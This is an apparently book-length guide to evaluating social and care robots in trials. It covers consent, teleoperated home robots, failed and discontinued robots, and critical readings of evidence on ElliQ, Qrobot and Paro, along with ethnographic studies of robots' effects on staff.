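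Asking for assent repeatedly is a practical way to notice when a participant objects to the robot. At every visit, a researcher explains the robot again and asks whether it may stay. Between visits, carers watch for signs such as turning away, covering the camera or leaving the room when the robot comes in. These signs are ambiguous, since a participant may leave the room because lunch is ready. If they recur, the team should switch the robot off for a few days and see whether the participant is calmer.

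Proxies also have limits. A daughter can report that her mother always hated being photographed, which observation would not reveal. But she cannot know how her mother feels about the robot this morning, and she may want the trial to continue because it gives her an hour to herself. A proxy's permission should therefore be necessary but not sufficient, and the session should end if the person refuses, even if the proxy has agreed.

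Deception is particularly hard to repair with people who have dementia. *Is it always watching?* told its interviewees that they were helping a company with a real product, although the robot was a composite of features from five others. The researchers later sent everyone an explanation and offered to withdraw their data, and nobody accepted. That remedy doesn't work for someone who can't read the explanation or connect it with an interview they no longer remember, so a Wizard of Oz study with people who have dementia needs a much stronger justification.

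### When a person sees through the robot

Hidden operators used to be a research method, but companies now sell household robots that people control remotely. The Norwegian-American company 1X sells a humanoid called NEO for $20,000 or $499 a month. *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026) reported in July that NEO was due in American homes at the end of 2026 and that operators would control it at first. Tau Robotics charges $30 an hour for a cleaning robot that a person controls from elsewhere, and *Present-Day Developments* (De La Cruz, 2026) describes a woman in San Francisco who thought it did a solid job. Such robots are still uncommon. According to *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (CBS News, 2026), start-ups were only beginning to test humanoids in homes in August, and experts expected wider use to take years.

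NEO's operators wear virtual reality headsets and take over during periods that the owner schedules, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* stresses that they can see around the home while they work. 1X lets owners block any session they have not approved, mark rooms as off limits and have the software blur people, although its chief executive conceded to The Jerusalem Post that a security breach is always possible. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes published answers in which 1X says that it does not sell the data or build profiles from them, and that owners can opt out of helping to improve the robot.

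Only the owner has these controls. A partner, a child or a visitor may not know that a session is under way. Blurring people also leaves private objects visible, such as a bank letter on the table. The owner may not be entirely free to choose privacy either. 1X's chief executive described privacy as a sliding scale on which the robot works better the more data the owner gives up. An owner who needs help with the dishes because of arthritis therefore loses more by choosing privacy than one who merely dislikes washing up.

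The consent form for a trial should cover the operator, who is a direct stakeholder, and state who can watch, from where and under what rules. The robot should show everyone in the room when a person is in control, for instance with a light and a spoken announcement. Researchers can test the promised safeguards by asking an operator to try to start a session without approval, steer towards a forbidden room, or read a page left on the table while blurring is switched on. The log should record the start, end and purpose of every session, and the household should be able to read it.

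### A robot barista that few people visited twice

*Faulty Coffees* (Wilson, Robb and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually frank account of a trial that broke down. The trial tested whether a service robot would keep people's interest longer if it told small stories. The researchers placed a talking robot head, connected to a coffee machine, in the bistro of a housing complex for people over 50 in Stockton, England, for five weeks. Residents named it Basil, after the hotel manager in a television comedy. Each resident could have one free coffee a day. While serving, Basil shared a fact about the area and mentioned activities such as bingo. It presented this information as a story to some residents and plainly to others.

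The robot served 44 coffees to 32 people. One person had four, two had three, five had two and the other 24 had one. (Wilson and colleagues report 23, which does not fit their totals.) Only eight customers returned, and they were split between two styles of talk, so the team could not answer its question. These figures are also uncertain, because the robot recognised people by numbered loyalty cards, which residents lost and lent to each other. Only five residents and two members of staff gave exit interviews.

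Participants had many reasons not to return. At lunchtime the robot and the residents could hardly hear each other. One man never got a coffee, and another participant got none after removing the cup too early. The coffee was lukewarm at first, and in the second week the machine broke down and a researcher had to repair it. The menu offered espresso and macchiato, but the staff said most residents knew "two types of coffee: black and white". The bistro staff could also make a cup faster, and some participants seldom drank coffee.

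The research procedures added obstacles. After some users skipped every questionnaire in an earlier trial, the team had moved the questions to a tablet, where people answered them while the coffee brewed. The text was too small for many residents, and some had never used a touchscreen. Staff had to help them, which took a long time with people who had poor sight. New participants also had to complete a consent form before their first coffee. Anyone who needed a busy waiter's help with the form may have agreed without a proper chance to ask questions.

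The trial can't show which of these causes kept people away. A team could narrow them down by comparing people whose first coffee went smoothly with people whose first attempt failed. If both groups were equally likely to stay away, repairs alone would not have brought them back. The staff thought residents had tried the robot because it was new and free, and probably would not have paid a pound for it.

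Wilson and colleagues still learned a good deal about values. The robot, Basil, was meant to give staff more time to talk with residents, but it took up more of their time. Staff spent some of that time helping residents, so the robot's faults may have increased human contact. Staff also explained that lunch in the bistro was the only company some residents had, and one participant missed having a person to talk to when using the robot. A more reliable robot might have done more harm to human contact, and a team that looked only at coffees served would have missed that risk.

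### Logging breakdowns

Engineers usually record a breakdown so that they can repair it, but an evaluator also needs to know how it affected the people present. Suppose the hypothetical medicine robot stays silent one morning. The woman may miss her tablet, which affects her safety. If she used to remember without help and no longer does, she has lost some independence, and this would have gone unnoticed if the robot had kept working. She may also think she pressed something wrong. The participant who took the cup away too early blamed only themselves, although a better machine would have indicated when to wait.

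Each log entry should therefore include who noticed the fault and what that person did next, along with details of any repair. Staff and family members need a quick way to add their own entries, because the robot's software cannot register, for example, that a waiter repeated its questions to a deaf customer. The log should also include near misses. In early tests of the New York barrels, a robot that lost its signal could keep carrying out its last command. Bu and colleagues added a circuit that stopped the motors after one second without a signal, and the operators had to hold down a button for the robot to move.

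Researchers often exclude sessions with faults from their analysis. This can be right when they are comparing two ways for a robot to talk, but it distorts a judgement about values because it removes the people whom the robot served worst. They can report the results with and without those sessions. They should also decide beforehand which faults will pause the trial. For the medicine robot, announcing the wrong dose once would be enough, but mispronouncing a name would not.

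### Taking the robot away

Even if a robot never fails, people may miss it when it is taken away at the end of the trial. *I don't Want You to Die* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) cites a four-year study of 19 families with a reading robot as evidence of attachment. Eighteen of the families kept the robot after their children had outgrown it, and they went on charging it and displayed it in places that meant something to them. Families can't do this if the research team collects the robot on the last day.

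Companies can also shut down a robot without asking the people who use it. The firm behind Jibo, the home robot used in the student wellbeing trial, failed in 2018, and owners mourned on social media when they learned that its servers would close. Moxie, a robot that taught children social skills such as taking turns, had reached tens of thousands of American families when its maker, Embodied, ran out of money and announced in late 2024 that it would close. Parents posted videos of children sobbing and begging someone to save Moxie. Embodied sent parents a letter to help them explain the shutdown and released OpenMoxie, software meant to keep the robots running, but Yang and colleagues judged that the software came too late and was too technical for most families.

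They then asked 72 American adults who was responsible for the children's distress. Participants most often named the company, but also parents, developers, marketers and the government. Many thought the robot should have kept some basic functions without the internet. One objected that its makers had programmed it "to more or less simulate death". Participants were almost evenly split on whether a service should have to continue after a company closes, and opponents cited the cost and the risk of unhealthy dependence. All participants had first watched a four-minute film of distressed children, chosen from 11 videos, so their answers show how people assign blame after seeing the harm, but not how many children suffered or for how long.

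One response is to limit attachment from the start. Julie Robillard, who studies emotional exchanges between people and robots, told UBC Magazine that she was looking for a level at which people engage without coming to feel that they cannot live without the robot. This would soften the ending. But a team that deliberately makes a robot less lovable may also reduce the comfort it gives, and nobody can set the right level for every lonely person in advance. Limiting attachment therefore does not replace an exit plan, which the participants should see before they agree to take part. It should settle at least the following:

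- When the robot will leave, who will remind the participants beforehand, and whether they can keep it or buy it.
- What will take over its tasks. In the invented example, the son agrees to start telephoning again a week before the robot goes, and the woman gets a simple pillbox with an alarm.
- Which functions will still work if the manufacturer closes its servers, and who will pay for repairs.
- Who will visit or call afterwards to ask how the person is managing. The same visit can help show what the robot had changed.
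- What will happen to the recordings and to everything the robot has learned about the person.

Ending a trial involves more than deleting files. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) notes that a robot which adapts to its user also holds learned models of that person, and that habits formed for one user can persist unintentionally. A medicine robot that spoke loudly at eight o'clock because its owner was hard of hearing should not still do so in the next household. The paper also recommends forgetting during use, since old data can keep a robot adapted to how its user used to be.

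Some trials end because the owner dies. Clara Xi, a doctoral student at the University of Calgary who is conducting her study at the University of Manitoba, is working with older people on what should then happen to a companion robot and the secrets stored on it. The project was still under way in October, when she told Sweatman (2026), in *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI*, "We don't know the answers." The law also leaves much of this open, since the GDPR does not protect dead people's data, although individual countries may make their own rules.

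Until there are better answers, researchers can ask each participant at the start what they want and write it down. The woman in the invented example might leave her son the photographs but want nobody to read how often she refused her tablets. She can change these instructions later, just as she can change whom the robot informs about a missed dose. Her instructions cannot override the right of the neighbour, who is still alive, to have any recording of his voice deleted.

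## Telling a benefit from use and liking

Thousands of logged conversations and favourable questionnaire responses from a trial do not prove that the robot helped. Evidence on three robots (ElliQ, Qrobot and Paro) shows that the same robot can perform quite differently on use, mood and people's relationships with one another.

### Four kinds of outcome

*Engagement Is Not Transfer* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sorts the results of a robot trial into four kinds. The paper is about autistic children, but the distinctions also apply to the invented example of the medicine robot.

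| Outcome | What it covers | With the medicine robot (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | How much and how willingly people use the robot, and how easy they find it | She talks to it five times a day |
| Feelings (affective outcomes) | Changes in mood, such as less anxiety or loneliness | She worries less about forgetting a tablet |
| Transfer | Benefits in life away from the robot | She remembers her tablets while staying with her sister |
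| Change in the household (ecological outcomes) | Effects on other people's time, contact and routines | Her son stops telephoning |

Most benefits require some engagement with the robot, but engagement is weak evidence of transfer to life away from it, because a log covers only the time people spend with the robot. Suppose a boy correctly names the emotion on a robot's screen nine times out of ten. The log would look the same whether he now also notices when his sister is upset or has only learned to match pictures with words.

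The qualities that make a robot pleasant may even hinder transfer. A robot waits for an answer, repeats itself without getting annoyed and shows sadness the same way every time. Many researchers hope this makes it a *scaffold*, an easier partner with whom a child can practise before trying the same thing with people. But people interrupt, lose patience and look sad in many different ways, and a child cannot get used to that by practising with a machine that never does it. Meng and colleagues call this possibility a "comfort trap" and present it as a hypothesis, since they did not measure how well children cope with uncertainty.

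Engagement figures also don't show what the robot has replaced. Half an hour with a robot might have replaced television or a visit from a neighbour. To find out, researchers need to record how people spend their time, for instance in a short diary, before the robot arrives and again once people are used to it.

Use of a robot can fall because the robot has worked. For example, a user may learn her routine and no longer need reminders. A team that reported only engagement would record this as a failure.

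### A 95% reduction in loneliness

ElliQ is a talking robot that Intuition Robotics designed to reduce loneliness among older people at home. It looks like a small table lamp beside a touchscreen. It turns towards its user, starts conversations without being asked, and suggests games, exercises and video calls. In May 2022 the New York State Office for the Aging announced that it would give more than 800 of these robots to residents, and in August 2023 the office announced a 95% reduction in loneliness.

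The claim exists in two versions. WAMC (2023), a public radio station, reported that the office's acting director, Greg Olsen, said the programme had reduced loneliness by 95%. Fortune (2023) wrote instead that 95% of users had reported a reduction. On the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a common questionnaire that runs from 20 to 80, a woman who scores 50 is 30 points above the minimum. A 95% reduction would leave her at about 21, so she would hardly ever feel lonely. The second version would be true even if nearly everyone felt only slightly less lonely. The company uses the second version, according to the University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB, 2026).

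Accounts also differ on how many people the figure covers. *State lauds use of 'empathetic' robots in care of elderly*, an article in the local newspaper The Altamont Enterprise, described the state's report as based on 800 users. But 800 was roughly the number of robots the state planned to give out, and only a little over 300 had reached people by September 2023, according to Fortune. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) put the sample at 107 people who had owned the robot for at least 30 days. If 95% of them reported feeling less lonely, that is about 102 people.

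Broadbent and colleagues, who include the company's chief executive, do not give the question New York asked or say how many people left it unanswered or had already returned their robots. They mention no comparison group. However, some of the 107 people also took part in a larger survey of ElliQ users in the United States and Canada, which the paper describes in more detail, so New York's question may have been similar to those in that survey.

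Of the 278 people approached in that survey, 173 answered, and 80% of those agreed that they felt less lonely when the robot was with them. ElliQ presented the questions itself, and some people may be reluctant to tell a companion that it has not helped, particularly if they worry that someone will take it away. Those who answered had also used the robot on more days than those who did not. The share of all 278 who felt less lonely could be anywhere from 50%, if none of the 105 people who didn't answer felt less lonely, to 87%, if all of them did. The survey covered only people with at least 30 days of use, so this range leaves out anyone who gave up in the first month.

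The New York figure therefore shows only that about a hundred older people who had kept the robot for a month or more said they felt less lonely. This is still useful evidence, because people who found the robot useless or irritating would probably not have answered so favourably, and Broadbent and colleagues acknowledge that how often it spoke up annoyed some users. But the figure does not show how much less lonely people felt, whether the robot was the cause, or how the other recipients fared. People can also feel less lonely without seeing more people.

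The state also reported that people used ElliQ more than 30 times a day, six days a week, for a total of 23 minutes a day, so an average interaction lasted about 45 seconds. More than three quarters of the interactions concerned people's social, physical or mental wellbeing, but that does not show whether they did any good.

In the larger survey, 56% agreed that the robot helped them connect with other people, which is closer to evidence of transfer. Demaitre (2024), in *CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics' ElliQ provides companionship*, took this as a sign that robots can bring people together rather than replace human contact. That may be right, but nobody counted calls or visits, and someone who makes more video calls to a daughter may also get fewer visits from her. The article also says that the study had randomised controls, but the paper describes none. The lead researcher,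 Elizabeth Broadbent, told Demaitre that the company had mainly run the study itself and that a randomised trial should come next.

### What a comparison adds, and what Texas could add

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) reports a trial in Japan with people aged 65 and over who lived alone and scored as lonely on a short questionnaire. The recruitment flyers invited people to chat with a robot and did not emphasise loneliness, so participants had less reason to expect to feel less lonely. The researchers randomly assigned 36 people to receive the robot immediately for four weeks and a comparison group of 37 to receive it after a waiting period. Participants became less lonely with the robot.

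The waiting group matters because people often join a programme during a bad spell, and some of them will feel better a few weeks later whatever happens. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. New York offered its robots to isolated older people. If researchers only ask these users whether they feel better, they will credit the robot with any such recovery. People in a waiting group recover in the same way, so researchers can subtract their improvement from that of the robot users.

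Murayama and Takase (2026) later pooled the results of the 67 people who completed the programme, in *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention*. Scores fell by an average of 2.6 points on the 20-to-80 scale during the four weeks with the robot, with individual changes ranging from a fall of 18 points to a rise of 13. These figures do not include a comparison with the waiting group, so some of the average fall may be regression to the mean.

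The results provide little direct evidence about ElliQ, because human operators talked to participants through the Japanese robot, and families could also use it to talk to them. The participants may have felt less lonely because they were in touch with people. Telephone calls from the same operators would be a fairer comparison for this kind of robot than a waiting period.

Reviews of similar studies find mixed results. *AI Applications to Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults*, a 2025 review of nine studies, found significant reductions in loneliness in six and none in the other three. It suggested that those three might have been too short or too small, or involved too little contact. That is possible, but small samples can also produce favourable results by chance, and a robot may have no effect. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (2026) found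 both positive and null results. In one study, 30 people with a care robot became less lonely than 30 people without one. In another, 15 people improved after meeting a robot repeatedly, but the study had no comparison group.

In October 2026, the University of Texas Medical Branch was recruiting people aged 65 and over to live with ElliQ for about eight weeks. Melissa Morrow, who leads the study, said, "If ElliQ doesn't fit into someone's life, that is a finding too." The study could fill a gap in the New York evidence if the team follows everyone who starts and interviews those who switch the robot off early. People may also speak more freely to a university researcher than to the robot.

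If everyone in the Texas study receives a robot, however, the study will not show how much ElliQ reduces loneliness. The researchers could still learn more than New York did by measuring loneliness on an established scale before the robot arrives, asking people to record their calls and visits, and phoning them some weeks after the robot has gone. Novelty may still affect the results at eight weeks, whereas people in the earlier survey had been registered for nine months on average.

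### Taking Qrobot away from autistic children

Qrobot is a desktop robot shaped like the penguin mascot of the Chinese messaging service QQ. It answers spoken commands, plays stories and quizzes, and has activities in which children name the feelings of people in pictures. Meng and colleagues studied 40 autistic children aged 5 to 9 who had used it for no more than three months. Twenty children, chosen at random, kept the robot for another eight weeks, while the families of the other 20 put it out of sight and reach. The researchers tested the children at the start, after four weeks and after eight weeks. At the last test, they had usable results for 19 children who kept the robot and 18 who did not.

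The table shows average scores. The last column expresses the gap between the groups at week eight in standard deviations.

| Measure | Robot kept, start to week 8 | Robot removed, start to week 8 | Gap at week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social motivation, rated by guardian | 35.1 to 30.2 | 32.8 to 41.2 | 1.75, better without |
| Empathy, rated by guardian | 37.4 to 34.9 | 34.8 to 40.6 | 0.90, better without |
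| Recognising emotions from photographs of eyes, test taken by child | 13.8 to 13.3 | 13.8 to 16.6 | 1.08, better without |
| Anxiety, rated by guardian (lower is better) | 37.8 to 32.6 | 40.4 to 40.2 | 0.92, better with |
| Anxiety and depression, rated by child (lower is better) | 64.0 to 40.2 | 69.2 to 68.8 | 2.30, better with |

All five gaps were large, and they were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The gap in social motivation was 1.75 standard deviations, which means that the average child without the robot scored higher than about 96% of those who kept it. But with so few children the estimates are rough, and the true gap in empathy could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.6 standard deviations.

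Social motivation and empathy scores fell among the children who kept Qrobot, but the engagement measures showed no sign of a problem. The children rated its ease of use at 98 out of 100, and 16 of their 19 guardians reported daily or near-daily use. One father said his son could answer the robot's questions about emotions but seemed confused or indifferent when his little sister cried. In the other group, one mother described her daughter fetching a blanket to cover her and telling her to rest.

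The calmer mood matters in its own right. Anxiety is common and serious among autistic children, and one parent said that tantrums had shortened from more than half an hour to about 20 minutes. A family might reasonably accept slower social progress in exchange for a calmer child. More interest in company also counts as an improvement on these measures, but the researchers interviewed guardians, not the children, who may have had their own views on how sociable they wanted to be.

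#### One trial in two papers

*Beyond Usability* (Meng, Long and colleagues, 2026) also reports an eight-week study in which some autistic children kept Qrobot and others lost it, but the families are the same as in the first paper. The ages and autism histories listed for individual children average to exactly the group figures in the first paper, and the same numbered parents tell the same stories. As with the Hobbit publications, a reviewer should count the two papers as one trial.

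Some figures differ between the two papers. In the first, 40 children entered the trial and 37 provided final results, while the second gives 44 and 40. The average social motivation score at week eight for children without the robot is 41.2 in one paper and 37.2 in the other. The lower figure would reduce the gap between the groups from 1.75 standard deviations to about 1.3. The second paper's statistical test also fits a group of 18 children without the robot, although the paper reports 21. Children without the robot did better on social motivation in both papers, but the size of the effect is uncertain until the researchers explain the discrepancies.

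#### How far to trust the result

Guardians knew whether the robot was still in the house, and those who had put it away may have watched more closely for signs of sociability, which could have inflated their ratings of social motivation and empathy. The children themselves completed the test with photographs of eyes, and the researchers scored it, so this is less likely to have affected the results, which were in the same direction. A general wish to report good news would not explain the pattern, because the guardians who kept the robot reported less anxiety but also less social motivation. Guardians could still have produced it if they held the fairly common belief that robots calm children and keep them from people.

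The effect on the children's own anxiety scores was very large, at 2.30 standard deviations, but it is weaker evidence than the smaller effect in the guardians' ratings. This is because the children's questionnaire is difficult for young children, and researchers read it aloud to all of the five- and six-year-olds at the start.

The groups also differed by chance. The children who lost the robot had an average autism history of 20.8 months, compared with 15.2 months for the others, so they may have already had more help and been more ready to turn to people. The results hardly changed when Meng and colleagues adjusted for this difference and for age, but they did not adjust for any others.

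Qrobot keeps no usage log, so the researchers had to rely on guardians' reports of how often the children used it and what they did with it. They could not check whether children who used it for three hours a day lost more interest in people than those who used it for 20 minutes. Such a pattern would strengthen the case that the robot caused the loss of interest.

The most important weakness is that other things also changed in the homes after the robot had gone. Of the 18 guardians in that group, 11 described more shared activities, such as reading or playing outdoors, and nine described more television or tablet use. The researchers had also advised these families on how to support a disappointed child. The children may have improved because their parents read to them more, and they might have improved just as much if the robot had stayed. A third group that kept the robot and also agreed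 to read together every day would help to separate the effect of reading from the effect of removing the robot.

#### Removal as a test of transfer

Meng and colleagues argue that taking a robot away can show whether it worked as a scaffold. If it did, children should keep their new skills and use them with people after the robot is gone, and children who still have the robot should do at least as well. If the robot has become a substitute for people, children who keep it should stay calm and engaged but make little social progress. The results fit this second pattern better.

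They don't rule out the first, however, because every child had already used Qrobot. Those who lost it may have improved partly because of what they had learned from it, which would also be transfer. To test this, researchers would need a group of similar children who had never had the robot. The trial therefore gives better grounds for testing planned breaks from a robot than for saying that these children should never have had one.

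A planned break can be useful in other trials too. In the invented example, the researchers could switch off the medicine robot for two weeks in the third month and give the woman an ordinary pillbox with an alarm. They would see whether she still takes her tablets and whether her son starts telephoning again. If he does not, that is a carryover effect, which would spoil a crossover trial but is what the researchers want to detect here. The break would be unsafe if a missed dose could seriously harm her, unless a nurse checked every day. She should also agree to it in advance, since she may have come to rely on the robot.

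### Paro, switched on and off

Paro is a robotic baby seal with soft fur. It moves its head, flippers and tail, makes seal-like sounds, and responds to touch and voices. Care homes use it mainly to comfort people with dementia. The largest early trial ran in Queensland, Australia, in 2014 and 2015 (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017, *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*). The researchers recruited 415 people with dementia in 28 care homes and assigned each home at random to Paro, the same seal with its robotic functions switched off, or usual care only. Residents in both seal groups spent 15 minutes alone with the seal, unguided, three times a week for ten weeks.

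Paro and the switched-off seal had the same fur, weight and face, and staff brought both to the residents equally often. Any difference between their effects should therefore come from Paro's movement, sounds and responses. The difference between the switched-off seal and usual care shows the effect of having something soft to hold, along with the extra attention and the break in routine. Most trials combine these two effects, and comparing only Paro with usual care would have made both look like effects of the robot.

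Observers coded videos of the residents. Residents with the working robot, Paro, looked at it and talked to it more than residents with the switched-off seal did. Compared with usual care, Paro also increased pleasure and reduced agitation in the videos, and residents with either seal showed a neutral expression less often. But the three groups did not differ on a separate questionnaire about agitation. Moyle and colleagues concluded that Paro was better than the switched-off seal only at encouraging engagement.

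Paro beat usual care on pleasure and the switched-off seal did not, but only a direct comparison between the seals can show whether Paro was better. One effect can fall just above the line for statistical significance and the other just below it. The direct comparison favoured Paro on engagement alone. The observers could also see which seals were moving, which may have influenced how they judged a resident's expression.

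For someone with advanced dementia, ten minutes of absorbed attention may be worth having even if it has no lasting effect. But a care home has to weigh that against the robot's price. Broadbent told Demaitre that a Paro cost about $3,000 to $5,000, far more than a stuffed animal. A home has less reason to pay the difference if it wants to calm its residents than if it wants to give them something to talk to.

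Later analyses of the same trial examined residents' movement and who gained most from Paro. Some residents wore activity armbands, and *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*, a 2021 review, reports that steps fell more by day and night among those with Paro. Fewer steps may mean that a person who used to pace in distress has become calmer, but they may be a loss for someone who already sits most of the day. According to *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people*, a 2023 review, people with milder cognitive impairment and less agitation gained more from Paro, and the researchers recommended it only for people with low to moderate agitation. These analyses help staff decide whom to offer the robot to, but they don't independently confirm the trial's results.

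Studies of other residents have often been more favourable. The same 2023 review describes nurses using Paro in group activities, where people with severe dementia had a stable quality of life and needed less psychiatric medication. *Increasing efficiency and well-being*, another 2023 review, includes three studies that found Paro stabilised or improved quality of life over seven to ten weeks, and two that found less loneliness. These results do not necessarily conflict with the Australian trial, because a nurse who uses the seal to start a conversation gives residents something they don't get when left alone with it. If the benefit depends on the nurse, though, a home that buys Paro to save staff time may lose that benefit. How much each favourable study shows also depends on what it compared Paro with.

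### Questions to ask about a reported benefit

Suppose the maker of the invented medicine robot advertises that 90% of users feel more in control of their day. A care provider who is thinking of buying it could ask:

- *Is 90% the share of people who improved, or the size of the improvement?* New York's 95% appeared in both forms. The provider should ask for average scores before and after, with the range of individual changes.
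- *How many people received a robot, and how many of them does the figure include?* The New York figure covered 107 people when the state planned to give out more than 800 robots. If the maker surveyed only current subscribers, anyone who disliked the robot enough to return it is missing.
- *Who asked the question?* ElliQ asked its users about itself in the larger survey. A woman might give the medicine robot a kinder answer than she would give her sister.
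- *How did similar people without the robot do over the same period?* The Japanese trial had a waiting group, so it could allow for people who would have felt better anyway.
- *Does the benefit appear when the robot is not there?* The children who kept Qrobot were calmer, but did worse on measures of how they related to people. For the medicine robot, the provider could ask how people manage during a weekend away.
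- *What else changed in the home?* Many parents did more with their children after Qrobot had gone.
- *Could something simpler do the same?* The switched-off Paro did much of what the working one did. A pillbox with an alarm would be a fair rival for the medicine robot.
- *Do the supporting studies involve different people?* Two papers on Qrobot describe one group of families. The maker's three favourable reports may likewise come from a single trial.

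## Observing effects on staff and passers-by

A robot's benefit can depend on extra work by people whom the researchers never asked. *Use of Robots in Critical Care*, a systematic review, describes an early study of TUG, a wheeled robot that carried medicines from a hospital pharmacy to the wards. The pharmacy's average time for handling an order fell by almost 30%, and the technicians used the time they saved for other work, worth an estimated $14,100 a year. But the robot could not sort the medicines and put them away on the wards, as the technicians had done. Nurses had to take over this work and were unhappy about it, which a study that measured only the pharmacy would have missed.

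A hospital can correct part of the error by subtracting the time staff spend helping a robot from the time it saves. Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, call the result released staff time. If a porter needs 12 minutes to carry a sample, and staff spend seven minutes loading, unloading and cleaning the robot, each trip releases five minutes. But the subtraction doesn't account for when staff spend those seven minutes, which may be split into three parts during the busiest hour of the shift.

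Siwek and Świetlicka tested how much timing matters by replaying 33,079 recorded transport requests from a German university hospital in a computer simulation. Dispatch software gave each job to a person or a robot, whichever it predicted would cause less delay. Although the software accounted for the help that robots need, 46% of robot trips began when no porter was free. The amount of staff time released overstated the porters' relief, because using robots displaced as much of their other work as carrying everything by hand did. When the researchers let robots set off only if an idle worker could help, calls to staff fell by half and delays also fell, mainly because the robots made fewer trips. Using people alone still gave the shortest average delays. The researchers had to assume how long loading and cleaning take, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere, but the results are a good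 reason to record when a robot asks for help as well as how often.

Some effects on other people are unrelated to time. In *Ripple Effects of an Embedded Social Agent*, Lee, Kiesler and colleagues (2012) studied a robot that delivered snacks in a workplace for four months. Employees became protective of it and copied its behaviour, and some compared how it treated them and grew jealous. Norwegian SciTech News' *An automated box on wheels* (2021) describes hospital transport robots that spoke in a strong local dialect. The parent of a gravely ill child found solace in watching them order walls to get out of the way. Few researchers would have thought to include jealousy or solace in a questionnaire, so researchers need a method that can find unexpected effects.

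### Watching a shift

*Ethnography* combines long observation of people in their ordinary surroundings with interviews, and mainly produces a detailed description rather than a score. To study effects on staff, it is usually better to follow a worker than the robot, because the work the robot creates continues after it leaves the ward. In *Designing for Caregiving*, Stegner and Mutlu observed caregivers' shifts in housing for older people, without taking part, and interviewed the caregivers afterwards. Observation should begin before the robot arrives, because researchers may otherwise blame it for interruptions that were already common.

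The observer stands where work passes from one person to another, such as the medicine room, the nurses' station or the lift, and returns at different times, including nights and weekends. It helps to stay out of the way and leave the robot's problems to the staff, because an observer who frees a stuck robot won't see how the staff would have handled it.

Useful notes record the time, who was present, what each person was doing just before the robot acted, and who finished the interrupted task. They keep events separate from guesses about feelings. In the invented example of the medicine robot, an observer in the older woman's kitchen might write: "8.00. Aide kneeling, fastening left shoe. Robot gives reminder. Aide gets up, fetches tablets and water. 8.03, back to shoe." A separate column might contain "Annoyed?" The robot's log would show a reminder followed by an opened box, as if the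 robot had succeeded without the aide's help. The observer can later ask the aide whether she resented the interruption or was glad of it because she had forgotten the tablets.

Researchers code these notes as they would interview transcripts, using labels such as "helps robot" or "waits for robot", and compare all the passages that share a code. If staff help willingly in the afternoon but ignore the robot in the morning, the researchers look for mornings when somebody did help and ask what was different. In *grounded theory*, they build an explanation from such comparisons instead of starting from a hypothesis. Others can then test the explanation with counts.

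The method's weakness is that observers can easily find what they expect, since they choose what to write down. To guard against this, they can record their expectations before the first visit, note when the robot saves work as carefully as when it creates work, and give some of the notes to a colleague to code independently. Veling also recommends that researchers treat their own role and background, including their effect on the staff, as part of the study.

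### One robot in two kinds of hospital unit

*Robots in organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008) is an ethnographic study of a delivery robot in an American hospital. Staff in post-partum units, which care for mothers after birth, made the robot part of their routine, while staff in medical units resented it. The medical staff had little tolerance for interruptions and felt that the robot's drawbacks outweighed its benefits. It also often broke down in their crowded, cluttered corridors. Mutlu and Forlizzi traced these differences to patients' needs, which shaped the pace of work, the staff's goals and the use of space.

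*A robot as a co-worker?* (Boinot, 2010), a short summary of the study, reports that the robot came to both units at fixed times and needed someone to load linen into it. In the cancer unit, the person meant to load it might be away taking a patient to the operating room, and then the robot could not do its job. In the post-natal unit, a maintenance worker who did not have to move patients was always there to load it.

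The robot also announced its arrival without checking whether anyone was busy. Bakadesuyo's *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, a blog post about the research, quotes a nurse who was on the phone when it arrived and threatened to kick it in the camera. Some of her colleagues did kick it. Another worker was insulted that staff stood aside for patients while the robot "just barrels right on", but a worker in the post-natal ward called it "my buddy". The quotations are second-hand, but they fit what Mutlu and Forlizzi reported about interruptions.

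The study can't show how much each cause contributed, because the units differed in several ways at once. A hospital could find out more by changing one thing at a time. If medical staff could silence the announcements and still resented the robot, the loading or the blocked corridors would be more likely causes. Aethon, the maker, used the findings to improve the robot's design, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Mutlu's work on robots in NewScientist*.

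### Three robots in a Japanese care home

The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months in a Japanese care home he called Sakura, which had 37 care staff and 80 residents with an average age of 89. He told Danely in *Relatives and Robots* that he first watched how staff gave care without robots. He then followed the introduction of three robots, Hug, Paro and Pepper. Hug lifted people, which is among the hardest jobs in a care home. Paro was a robotic seal, and Pepper was a humanoid that helped with recreation and exercise. His fieldwork for the wider project ran from 2016 to 2020.

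Sakura's staff refused to use the lifting robot Hug, although they seemed to need it. *Review of Wright, James. Robots Won't Save Japan* (Marshall, 2023) reports that 86% of them complained of back pain, and that a resident who needed lifting needed it eight times a day. Before each lift, somebody had to move the robot to the resident. *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?* (Hundt, 2024) reports that it was too large for some rooms and hallways and caused traffic jams. Carers also lost some of the joking and gossip that went with lifting by hand, and one told Wright that the robot moved residents "like a piece of luggage". A trial that measured only the strain on carers' backs could have recommended Hug without discovering these problems.

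All three robots created work that nobody had planned for. Staff had to clean, store, update and move them, and Marshall notes that the robots were of little use to residents unless staff took part at the same time. Wright concluded that the robots displaced human labour without replacing it. Carers spent less of their effort on the skilled work of talking to residents and getting to know them, and more on handling machines.

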